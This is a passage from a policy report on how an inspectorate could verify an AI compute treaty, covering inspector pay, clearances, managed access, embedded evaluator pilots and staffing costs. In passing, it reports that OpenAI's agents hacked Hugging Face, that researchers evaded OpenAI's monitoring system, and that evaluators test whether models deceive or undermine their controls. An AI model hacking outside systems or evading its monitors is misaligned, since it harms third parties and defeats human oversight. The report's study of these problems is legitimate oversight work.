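A treaty would need the fewest people on site for the hardest tasks. Harack and colleagues think a reasonable number of inspectors could manage the physical work if they checked everything once at the start and only small portions afterwards, for example after repairs. Computers would do the routine re-runs, and if the two sides tolerated only a few faults a year, specialists would need to visit each site only a few times a year.

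### What the IAEA knows about AI

The IAEA has some AI expertise of its own. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, its report on a January 2025 workshop in Vienna, its staff were already using AI to sort open-source information and review surveillance footage. The agency still brought in 30 outside speakers and experts to explain the state of the technology, show how other organisations used it and help with its own projects.

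The recommendations are mostly sensible advice for an organisation learning to use AI, such as starting small, improving its data, training staff to understand the technology and having people check the results. Participants also preferred small, specialised models to large general ones for many tasks. This is practical given the agency's limited computing equipment and strict security rules, but it gives staff little experience of the very large models a treaty would cover.

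Parts of the report are dated. One passage says that AI only generates patterns from data and does not reason, but by mid-2026 the British institute expected new staff to direct AI agents routinely. The workshop covered AI only as a tool for nuclear inspectors or a risk to their work, since inspecting AI itself was outside its purpose. Even so, its coverage suggests that the IAEA has people who can apply AI models but few, if any, who could audit a company that trains them.

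### Testing the pay gap

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, see pay as a serious obstacle to hiring. They say inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers who develop the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. On these figures, the engineers earn 4 to 37 times as much.

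The figure for inspectors is about right. Four of the IAEA's vacancy notices give current starting pay: *Associate SG Information Analyst (State Declarations)(P2)*, *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)*, *Nuclear Safety Officer(P4)* and *Senior Inspector(P5)*. The pay in each is a base salary plus a cost-of-living adjustment. A P3 inspector, for example, starts on $71,335 plus $35,382.

However, these salaries are tax-free, unlike the engineers', so the table compares rough take-home pay. The figures are based on assumed tax rates of 30% for government salaries, 35–40% for METR's and 40–50% for the engineers', and an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

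| Job | Advertised or reported pay | Rough pay after tax |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA analyst, P2 | $86,000 | $86,000 |
| IAEA inspector, P3 | $107,000 | $107,000 |
| IAEA specialist, P4 | $134,000 | $134,000 |
| IAEA senior inspector, P5 | $157,000 | $157,000 |
| AI Security Institute researcher, level 4 | £85,000–95,000 | $79,000–88,000 |
| CAISI research scientist | $121,000–195,000 | $84,000–137,000 |
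| METR evaluator | $286,000–503,000 | $186,000–302,000 |
| Senior engineer at a leading AI company | $500,000–3 million | $300,000–1.5 million |

An inspectorate would not need to hire the engineers in the last row. METR's evaluators are a better comparison because they already do much of the work. They take home about 1.7 to 2.8 times as much as a P3 inspector. METR pays some other specialists more. It offers up to $579,000 in *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, and says in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* that it may go well above its usual $450,000 limit for exceptional researchers.

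A P3 inspector takes home more than a typical recruit to the government-run AI Security Institute, which still employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some good people will evidently accept much less than a company would pay them. But the institute can also offer early access to new models, plenty of computing power and the freedom to publish. An inspectorate bound to secrecy could let its staff publish little.

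Governments can't always find the people they want either. When NIST advertised for another CAISI evaluator, it used a special power to hire directly because of a "severe shortage of candidates". IAEA pay would probably attract some capable younger specialists, but the agency would have trouble keeping them or recruiting the senior people who train others.

The UN scale leaves little room to pay more. The IAEA's *Information Technology Security Officer(P3)* shows that the agency pays computer specialists on the same grades as physicists. Promotion depends largely on experience. The IAEA's *Professional staff* lists requirements of seven years of experience for P4, ten for P5 and 15 for directors, which would keep many of the people who know the newest AI methods best out of those grades. Even the highest grade in the *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories*, published by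 the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), which oversees UN pay, has a net base salary of $173,372. If its cost-of-living adjustment were the same percentage as a senior inspector's, the total would be about $264,000, less than METR's best-paid evaluators take home.

### Ways to find the people

#### A special allowance

The IAEA could not change this pay scale by itself. Pagan (2026), in *Impact on the post adjustment classification of duty stations*, notes that the 2026 scale follows from a UN General Assembly resolution. Negotiators could place a new inspectorate outside the UN pay system, or keep the scale and add an allowance.

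Britain pays some of its AI researchers an allowance on top of their civil service salary. A level 4 researcher at the AI Security Institute receives a base salary of £44,195 and a "technical allowance" of £40,805 to £50,805, which roughly doubles their pay. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026) lists a salary of £45,505 to £51,241 for work in a related field. If an inspectorate paid its P3 specialists an allowance equal to their base salary, they would receive about $178,000 tax-free, close to the lower end of the salary range for a METR evaluator.

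For 50 specialists, the allowance would cost about $3.6 million a year, which is roughly the price of 115 H100 chips and small compared with the value of the chips under inspection. Resentment might be a bigger problem than cost, because a nuclear inspector with 15 years' experience could end up working beside a newcomer who earned more.

A treaty between only two states might avoid the UN pay scale, because each government could use its own inspectors and pay them what it liked. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that states used their own inspectors in 95% of the bilateral cases. For a wider treaty, the Centre's authors favour a new international organisation and do not want to give the IAEA the extra job.

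#### Secondment and mixed teams

Another option is to borrow people, as the IAEA already does with "cost-free experts", whose governments pay them while they work for the agency. Germany and Russia provided experts or junior staff for its AI workshop. CAISI also plans to use guest researchers and partnerships with non-profits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

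Secondment would suit AI in one respect, because an auditor who arrived with fresh knowledge and left after two or three years might be more useful than one who stayed for ten and fell behind. However, the OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this limit for a loss of expertise. Permanent staff could preserve what the organisation knew about each site.

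A mixed team for a large data centre might have two former nuclear inspectors to lead the visit and check the inventory, an engineer for power and cooling, a hardware security specialist for the taps, and a machine-learning engineer on call. The IAEA's instrumentation engineers already accompany its inspectors. Most of such a team could come from professions where pay is closer to UN levels than it is in machine learning.

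The inspectorate could also train its own recruits. The IAEA runs a safeguards traineeship that lasts about eight months and next begins in February 2027 (IAEA, 2026). The programme aims to produce more qualified candidates from developing countries, according to *Consultant*, the IAEA's notice for the programme's coordinator. A similar course for young programmers would take longer to produce good auditors, but many of them would come from countries with no leading AI company to protect.

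#### Automated analysis

AI agents could do part of the specialists' work by reading all of an operator's training code, comparing it with the declared jobs and giving a human expert a short list of suspicious passages. One specialist might then cover many more sites. The IAEA concluded at its workshop that AI could not replace its inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. An inspectorate for AI compute would probably need the same rule at first, if only because governments would not accept an accusation that no person could explain.

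The best models for this work come from the companies that inspectors would be auditing, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust the other country's models to judge its own country's code. Each side could run its own model on the same records inside the evaluation room, and human experts could examine any disagreement. Inspectors could test these models with the same planted violations they use to check the evaluation room. OpenAI's monitoring system was partly an automated inspector, and the two researchers from METR and Redwood Research found ways around it in only three weeks.

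### Auditors who know the companies too well

The people best qualified to audit an AI company are often its former employees. They know where its engineers keep the logs and which explanations sound wrong. But they may also own its shares, have friends there or hope to return. The IAEA recruits inspectors from the nuclear industry, but their conflict of interest is milder because few of them give up large sums of money by leaving the industry.

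Independent evaluators have a different weakness, since they depend on companies for access. In August 2026 three people spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful, but readers have to take METR's word for it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was also based on models and information that the participating companies had chosen to share. METR says in its job advertisement that people mention it as the obvious candidate to verify an agreement to pause AI development. A treaty would have to give any such verifier a legal right to the evidence.

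IAEA staff may not take instructions from any authority outside the agency, and an AI inspectorate could adopt the same rule. It could also require auditors to sell their shares in AI companies before starting, and to pledge not to work for a company they had audited for a year or two afterwards. Higher pay would make both conditions easier to accept.

Rules about past employers are harder to get right. If auditors had to wait two years before inspecting a former employer, their inside knowledge would be largely out of date by the time they could use it. If they could inspect its rivals immediately, the rivals would worry about their secrets getting out. They might have the same worry about anyone who had tested the defences of two competing companies within five months. A reasonable compromise would be to let former employees advise on how a company works, but leave the inspection and the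 final judgement to colleagues with no ties to it. The inspectorate would also have to consider which government had seconded an auditor, since an expert paid by the US government could hardly make the final judgement on an American data centre.

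## Security clearance, access and the protection of secrets

An auditor with the right skills and no ties to the company still needs permission to enter the building. Nuclear inspectors get this permission without an international security clearance, because no clearance exists that every state would recognise. The IAEA relies on its own staff rules instead, and each state can reject individual inspectors.

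### How nuclear inspectors get through the gate

IAEA inspectors are international civil servants, and the agency's Statute forbids them to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn at work. An American official who leaks classified information can go to prison. The IAEA can dismiss an inspector who breaks its rule, but the host state would find it hard to prosecute one, because inspectors have legal immunity for their official work.

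The model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, sets out how an inspector gets in:

1. The IAEA's Director General sends the state the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each proposed inspector.
2. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts.
3. If it does, the Director General designates the inspector for that state, which then has to grant any visa as quickly as possible.
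4. Before a routine visit, the IAEA tells the state which inspectors are coming. It gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for most others. It can make some routine visits without notice.
5. The state may send escorts, provided they don't delay or obstruct the inspectors.

A state can also withdraw its acceptance of an inspector later, and the IAEA then has to propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors. The Additional Protocol speeds up the procedure by treating a state's silence as consent after three months.

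Two other safeguards rules would suit a data centre. Nuclear inspectors may not operate a plant or give orders to its staff, so if they need a valve opened, they ask the operator. An inspector at a data centre could likewise ask an engineer to run a command instead of running it themselves. A state can also insist that inspectors read its most sensitive design information on its own premises, without sending a copy to the IAEA in Vienna. Inspectors could read training code the same way, on a computer that stays in a locked room.

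### Hiding the secret without hiding the answer

Article 7 of the Additional Protocol gives states a right to managed access. A state may ask for limits on a visit to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or security requirements, or to stop the spread of information that would help someone build a weapon. For example, it can cover equipment, agree a walking route or restrict the number of people who enter a room. The limits must still allow the IAEA to credibly establish that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

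The Chemical Weapons Convention lists similar measures for its inspections, including logging off computers. That measure would not work in a data centre, because inspectors would need to check the computers.

The arrangement for gas-centrifuge plants shows how managed access can work for decades. Around 1980 the plants' owners feared that inspectors would learn how their centrifuges worked, while the IAEA feared that operators would make weapons-grade uranium in halls that inspectors never entered. In 1983 six countries with the technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) reached a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate.

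Under this compromise, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking, on a limited number of unannounced visits each year. They follow an agreed route, look at the pipework and take radiation measurements. Since the 1990s they have also taken swipe samples. The outer casings hide the rotors, which are the most secret part.

The two-hour limit works because an operator needs longer than that to rearrange the pipes and remove the enriched gas. It would also work for hidden chips and cables in a data centre. But an operator can stop a forbidden job in seconds, so inspectors would still need taps that run continuously.

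Cases in Brazil and Iran show how far a state can restrict inspectors' access. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende plant. After months of argument, the IAEA agreed that inspectors would check the pipes and connections without seeing the centrifuges. In 2015 Iranian technicians took swipe samples themselves at Parchin, a military site, while the IAEA monitored them. The agency said it could vouch for the samples, but critics objected that the country under investigation had collected them.

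The United States went further in its Additional Protocol, which lets it exclude places and information of direct national security significance. Because the United States is a nuclear-weapon state, this exclusion deprived the IAEA of little of value. A similar exclusion could ruin an AI treaty, because either government could declare its most advanced data centres vital to national security and close them to inspectors.

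### When a state rejects the people who know most

Iran has repeatedly used its right to refuse inspectors. It barred 38 of them in January 2007, after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and two more in 2010. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several others. Grossi said they made up about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran and included people with unique knowledge of enrichment. He condemned the decision as disproportionate but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally allowed it.

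The IAEA could still send other inspectors, but they knew less about Iran's plants, so Iran could weaken inspections without refusing them outright. A state can exclude an inspector with one letter, whereas the IAEA needs more than a year to hire and train a replacement, who will still lack their predecessor's experience.

An AI inspectorate would be more exposed to this tactic because it would have fewer experts available as replacements. Suppose it employed 50 machine-learning specialists and 40 had worked for American companies. If China refused those 40 as a security risk, which it might sincerely believe them to be, ten people would have to cover every Chinese data centre.

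Negotiators could limit the harm done by refusals of inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state object to an inspector at any time, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days, and the state can't remove someone from a team once it has received notice of that team's inspection. An AI treaty could also cap the number of refusals per year, or let a state refuse an expert only if enough others with the same skill remained. Each side would probably want some right of refusal, since each would suspect the other's experts.

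### The spying charge in Iraq

Fear of espionage by inspectors is sometimes justified. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical, biological and missile programmes, alongside the IAEA's nuclear inspectors. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its experts and paid them. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military and security communications, partly through equipment hidden in the inspectors' remote monitoring system.

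UNSCOM had a legitimate reason to take an interest in Iraq's security services, because they were helping to hide the weapons programmes. But the services also protected Saddam Hussein, so anything inspectors learned about the concealment could help someone trying to overthrow him. Harack and colleagues attribute much of his obstruction to his fear of this. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and the targets included some of the same security organisations.

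The Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. This weakens the case for borrowing AI experts from governments, even though that would be a quick way to find them. After UNSCOM, a host would also have to consider what else a foreign tap or sensor might be collecting. Splitters that give the operator a copy of everything a tap sends out would help, since UNSCOM's hosts had no comparable way to check.

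### What a data centre has to protect

Nuclear plants hold secrets too. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which became the basis of the country's enrichment programme. But Pakistan still had to buy special materials and spend years learning to build the machines.

A stolen AI model works as soon as the thief has enough chips to run it. If its weights fill 1 TB, a pocket-sized drive that writes 1 GB per second could copy them in about 17 minutes. The owner would still have the original and might never notice the theft. Searching inspectors as they leave would stop the drive, but training methods are even harder to guard because an expert could remember a clever one after reading a few pages of code.

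The same building may hold customers' private conversations, company documents and medical records, and may also be used for military work. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Classified computing usually runs on separate systems, but a rival could learn something even from the number of chips a government had set aside for classified work.

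The audit's tasks expose these secrets to different degrees.

| Secret | Task that could expose it | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Counting chips | Little, if inspectors visit in person |
| Layout of the cluster | Checking building plans and cables | Covers and an agreed route |
| Model weights | Re-running workloads | An isolated room that releases only agreed answers |
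| Training methods | Reading code | A reading room, few readers and limits on their next job |
| Customer data | Re-running workloads | The same isolated room, with no human readers |
| Military work | Almost any visit | A separate site with its own rules |

Counting chips would therefore reveal little of what companies guard most closely, and nuclear-style managed access would be enough for much of that work. The work of machine-learning auditors would need far stronger safeguards, because they have to handle the secrets themselves. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors can examine the infrastructure without getting access to those sites.

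### Clearances and export rules

Seeing classified information requires a government clearance, but most of what AI companies keep secret is not classified. Companies and evaluators use their own checks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes background and reference checks, six levels of confidentiality, and training in which staff practise deflecting awkward questions. At METR, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output. An inspectorate could adopt these rules quickly, but they would hardly satisfy a government that expected foreign intelligence services to target its staff.

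If a government classified its leading models, or ran military work in the same data halls, inspectors would find it much harder to get access. An American applicant for a Top Secret clearance lists up to ten years of homes and jobs, along with foreign contacts, debts and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. The process often takes more than six months. An eight-month wait would take up a third of an auditor's two-year secondment.

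Foreigners usually can't apply for a security clearance. The United States grants full clearances only to its citizens, though foreigners can receive a limited authorisation in rare cases, and its officials treat close foreign ties as a risk. Britain normally expects ten years' residence for its highest level of vetting. China screens people who handle state secrets, requires them to get approval before travelling abroad, and keeps some restrictions in place after they leave the job. No inspector could meet both American and Chinese requirements, and an international inspector cleared by one country would look suspicious to the other.

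An AI treaty would have to let inspectors see classified information without a security clearance, and American nuclear regulations contain a precedent. A licensed plant can show an authorised IAEA inspector classified information relevant to the inspection, even though the inspector has no American clearance. This permission excludes Restricted Data, a separate category that covers nuclear weapons and some enrichment technology. The treaty could adopt the same approach, but negotiators would have to make sure that any similar exclusion did not cover evidence inspectors needed.

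Export law applies even when nothing is classified. Under American rules, a company that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. Letting a foreign national look at equipment can also be an export if it reveals how the technology works. A team with members from ten countries might therefore need permission for each nationality, and sending the team's notes to headquarters abroad could be another export.

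Model weights nearly came under these rules in 2025. In January the US Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. A future government could bring it back. China has its own controls on exporting some technologies and data. The United States already makes an exception for equipment sent to the IAEA for safeguards, but an AI inspectorate would need one that also covered information. Each country's legislature would probably have to pass a law, which would delay the start of inspections after a treaty is signed.

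### The trade-off between transparency and security

All these obstacles come from what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. A state has to reveal enough information to show that it is complying, but a rival may be able to use that information. They say the severity of the problem depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it is unrelated to the treaty, and how much the rival already knows from its own intelligence.

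Rivals can already find large data centres by satellite, so a state reveals little by declaring where they are. Access to the computing inside would reveal much more. The risk of exposing secrets is part of the reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system. The line between defensive and offensive work is so thin that inspectors would have had to collect information about ordinary biotechnology companies, including their trade secrets.

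The best way to protect secrets is to use checks that reveal only the agreed answer. Harack and colleagues argue that such checks might involve no trade-off between verification and secrecy. The information barriers built for warhead inspections and the isolated room for re-running AI workloads are both based on this idea. If each check released a single bit, pass or fail, 3,000 checks a day would take more than seven million years to release as many bits as a 1 TB model contains. Only short secrets, such as encryption keys, would still be at risk.

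This argument is strong as long as every check passes. After a failure, one bit would not be enough for the operator to prove its innocence or for the inspectorate to learn what had happened. Someone would have to look at the log, the code or the weights. Negotiators should therefore agree on the steps beforehand. These might be a second run on different equipment, then a review by experts from a country both sides accept, and only then a visit by the rival's own specialists. Such visits would be rare if honest operators seldom failed a check.

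Military chips are a harder problem because their location may itself be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest special hardware that would let inspectors monitor a chip's activity while making the chip impossible to locate accurately. But inspectors couldn't count the chips in a hidden cluster by hand or guard the monitoring equipment, and Cankaya's design depends on that equipment being physically protected. Rival powers would be unlikely to rely on the location-hiding hardware soon.

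### What companies allowed in late 2026

AI companies have begun to test how much access they can give outsiders. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish all the relevant information, since some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It also says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

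Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages staff to talk to them as colleagues. Under the publication rules quoted in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

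The first results show that redaction can keep important evidence from readers. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing parts.

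OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a narrower arrangement with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The rules also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that OpenAI agreed to let the team publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.

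Critics say this falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, when he also spoke of employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

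Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors, but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. For a treaty, the list of approved employees would be a serious weakness. Nuclear inspectors also work with escorts, but they can check what the escorts tell them against physical measurements. An auditor who can speak only to people the company chooses has fewer ways to find out what to ask.

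### Why a rival's inspector is a different visitor

These pilots show that outsiders can work with some of an AI company's secrets for weeks or months, and that the two sides can write workable rules on publication. They do not settle whether AI companies would tolerate inspectors, and they are weak evidence about whether a state would admit inspectors from a rival.

American courts could enforce a confidentiality agreement against METR. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, agreed on the scope and can decline to renew the arrangement. A credible report also earns them trust from customers and regulators. A Chinese inspector in the same office would work for a treaty body or for Beijing, would be beyond the reach of American courts after going home, and might come under pressure from Chinese intelligence. Chinese hosts would see an American inspector as just as dangerous. Anthropic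 redacted METR's report because the evidence could help other developers, and that reason would apply far more strongly to an inspector whose country was trying to catch up.

The decision would also belong to the state. A company might be willing to grant access when its government forbids it, or a government might sign a treaty that its companies dislike. Access is uncertain even for allies. In September 2026, about a month before it announced METR's access, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. This suggests that access for one trusted evaluator doesn't automatically extend to another, although a company's choice about a voluntary test doesn't show what Washington would do under a treaty.

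Arms control offers better evidence. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases and counted the warheads on selected missiles. Both sides could let a rival's officers stand beside some of their most secret equipment because covers hid the warheads' design but not their number. The visits continued for nine years, until the pandemic stopped them in 2020, and never resumed. Chips in a rack would be as easy to count under similar rules. Negotiators would learn more about a treaty from a reciprocal trial, in which Chinese and American inspectors counted chips in each other's older data centres, than from another domestic evaluator.

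## How large an inspectorate would be and what it could take from the IAEA

A reciprocal trial in a few older data centres would need a handful of inspectors. A treaty in force would need hundreds and possibly thousands, depending mainly on how many sites it covered and whether any inspectors stayed on site between visits.

### A staffing estimate

Suppose a treaty covered 100 large data centres, and four inspectors spent three days at each one every month:

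100 sites × 12 visits × 4 inspectors × 3 days = 14,400 person-days a year

If each inspector spent 100 days a year in the field and the rest on travel, training and reports, this would take 144 inspectors.

Twelve person-days is more than double the average for a nuclear verification, but it would not be enough to do the random checks and also inspect every repair by hand. The 230 random checks needed to detect 1,000 missing chips would take two and a half days. A site with 100,000 chips would also have about 1,100 repairs a month, and checking them all by hand would take another 11 or 12 days. The estimate therefore assumes that software matches most repairs to seal logs and camera footage.

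Inspectors would have other work too. The table adds rough figures for the tasks described in earlier sections.

| Work | Assumption | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 100 sites, as above | 14,400 |
| Chip factories | 20 plants, visited in the same way | 2,880 |
| Specialist checks | One expert at each data centre for three days, four times a year | 1,200 |
| Suspicious buildings | 100 in each of five countries, five days each | 2,500 |
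| Total | | 20,980 |

The total workload would require about 210 inspectors if each spent 100 days a year in the field, but that assumption may be too high. Nuclear Engineering International reports 14,000 field days for 2023, and the IAEA had about 385 designated inspectors in 2016, which works out to about 36 days each. Some designated inspectors mainly do other jobs, so a full-time inspector probably manages more. But at 36 days each, the data centre visits alone would require 400 people.

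The number of sites is even less certain, because no complete public count of AI data centres exists. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. In 2023 Baker collected estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres of all kinds, and cited a market analyst who said the number had doubled in about five years. At that rate there would now be roughly 150 to 1,500. Only some of these would hold advanced AI chips, so 100 is a reasonable round number for a treaty covering very large training runs, but it could be several times too low.

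| Sites | Person-days for monthly visits | Inspectors at 100 field days | Inspectors at 36 field days | Staff for two people always on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,440 | 14 | 40 | 100 |
| 100 | 14,400 | 144 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 144,000 | 1,440 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The last column assumes that each round-the-clock post takes five people. One thousand guards would cost about $107 million a year in salaries at a new P3 inspector's pay. Five people may be too few for a large site with several gates. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that 30 American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. At 30 people per site, 100 data centres would need 3,000 people, more than the IAEA's whole staff of 2,562.

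Permanent guards therefore affect the size of the inspectorate more than anything else except the number of sites. Sensors that both sides trusted could replace some guards. Monthly visits alone would be too infrequent for the largest sites, where a forbidden run could finish within days.

### What the IAEA could spare

The nuclear inspectors' 14,000 field days are close to the 14,400 in the estimate, so the IAEA's budget is a useful guide to the cost. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots nuclear verification €171.4 million a year, or 39% of the agency's operational budget of €436.1 million. That comes to about €12,000 per field day, including all support for the inspectors. At the same rate, monthly visits to 100 data centres would cost about €175 million a year, or €1.75 million per site. A site's 100,000 chips cost about $3.1 billion, so a year of inspections would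 cost less than 0.1% as much as the chips.

The AI industry could easily afford an inspectorate of this size, but the IAEA could not take it on within its present budget. Its member states kept the 2026 budget at the 2025 level in cash terms, without the 3.8% rise that the secretariat had proposed to cover higher prices. The agency's work is also growing. It already safeguards a record amount of nuclear material, and many governments have promised to help triple nuclear power capacity. For 2026, the agency listed €159.4 million of operational work that the regular budget does not fund.

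The draft budget for 2027 is flat again. The G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, described this as another 3.8% reduction. The EU warned that repeated flat budgets mean real cuts and will not be sustainable.

Governments are also slow to pay what they have agreed. According to the EU, they still owed €124.2 million of their 2025 contributions, nearly a third of the total. Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports Grossi's warning in June that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. The United States and China together provide 45% of the budget, and both increasingly pay late.

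A new organisation could have the same funding trouble. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW is missing a quarter of its annual €83 million budget, largely because the United States has not paid, and may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) notes that the State Department itself credits two WMD verification agencies with advancing American security.

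Late payment would matter more for an AI inspectorate, because the two countries with the most data centres to inspect would probably also pay the largest shares of its budget. Either could weaken the inspectorate by paying late, without refusing inspectors entry. Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring data centre operators to pay a fee in advance.

The IAEA could hardly lend out its Iran specialists for two years, even though Iran has suspended most inspections. Yonhap's *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal* (2026) quotes Grossi as saying the agency is ready to verify any agreement between Washington and Tehran. If one were reached, the agency would need those specialists back at short notice.

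### Baker's estimate from 2023

Baker compared the cost of inspecting AI chips with the cost of IAEA inspections in three ways. When he called the AI costs lower or roughly similar, he meant they were less than ten times the IAEA costs.

He first compared the IAEA's inspections, about 2,900 a year in 2019 and 2020, with his range of 100 to 1,000 large data centres and a small number of chip factories. The comparison depends on how often inspectors visit. With monthly visits, 100 sites would need 1,200 inspections a year, well below the IAEA's total, but 1,000 sites would need 12,000, about four times the total. The 1,500 sites at the top of the updated range would need 18,000, about six times the total. Growth in data centres since 2023 has therefore brought his worst case closer to the limit of his factor of ten, but it remains within it.

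Baker estimated that nuclear inspectors check about 140,000 items a year in physical inventories, plus about 25,000 seals. For AI, he assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, and that the world had 2.5 billion chips that a cheat could use. Inspectors would then need 58,000 to 580,000 random checks a year for a 90% chance of finding a violation. Baker weighed these figures against the size of the world economy, because the world would have to be much richer to make that many chips.

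The assumption of 2.5 billion chips was deliberately far above the real number, so growth in chip production has little effect on this part of the estimate. Improvements in chips and algorithms matter more because they reduce the number of chips needed for a violation. Suppose the world had 20 million AI chips and inspectors repeated their checks four times a year to catch 90-day runs. They would need about 5,800 checks a year if a violation took 32,000 chips, but about 102,000 if it took 1,800. At five minutes each, 102,000 checks would take about 1,070 working days, a small part of the 14,400 in the staffing estimate.

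Baker's last comparison was the cost of interrupting work for inspections. If nuclear plants lose two days of production a year to inspections, the world economy loses about 0.002% of its output. For AI, he made the extreme assumption that chips produced all of the world's output and that checking one chip would idle 100 for a day, which put the loss at 0.006%.

Baker called all these calculations extremely rough. They cover only inspections of chips with built-in devices for verifying their use, and they leave out the cost of developing and making those devices, as well as any permanent guards. Keeping two people at each of 1,000 sites at all times would give the inspectorate about four times as many staff as the IAEA. His estimate is good evidence that governments could afford to count chips, but weak evidence about the cost of a complete audit.

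### Which tools someone could copy now

Krawec looked at what an AI inspectorate could take from the IAEA tool by tool. She listed 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states and grouped them by where the information comes from: the state itself, the IAEA's own activities, or other sources. For each tool she looked for an equivalent in model development and in compute, then asked four questions about feasibility:

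- How complex would the tool be technically?
- Could one organisation or country introduce it alone?
- Who would be willing and able to do so?
- Would it take less than a year, several years or decades?

Her paper discusses three of the tools and their ratings in detail.

| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A public database of AI news, research and shipments | High |
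| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Extra reports by companies on compute use, outside audits and incidents | Medium |
| Physical inventory listing | A confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low |

Under the nuclear reporting scheme, states volunteer information that their agreements don't require, such as exports of uranium ore concentrate. They can also report more often than they have to, for example monthly instead of yearly. Krawec sees an early form of this in the system cards that AI companies publish with new models. She gives it only a medium rating because companies could stop at any time.

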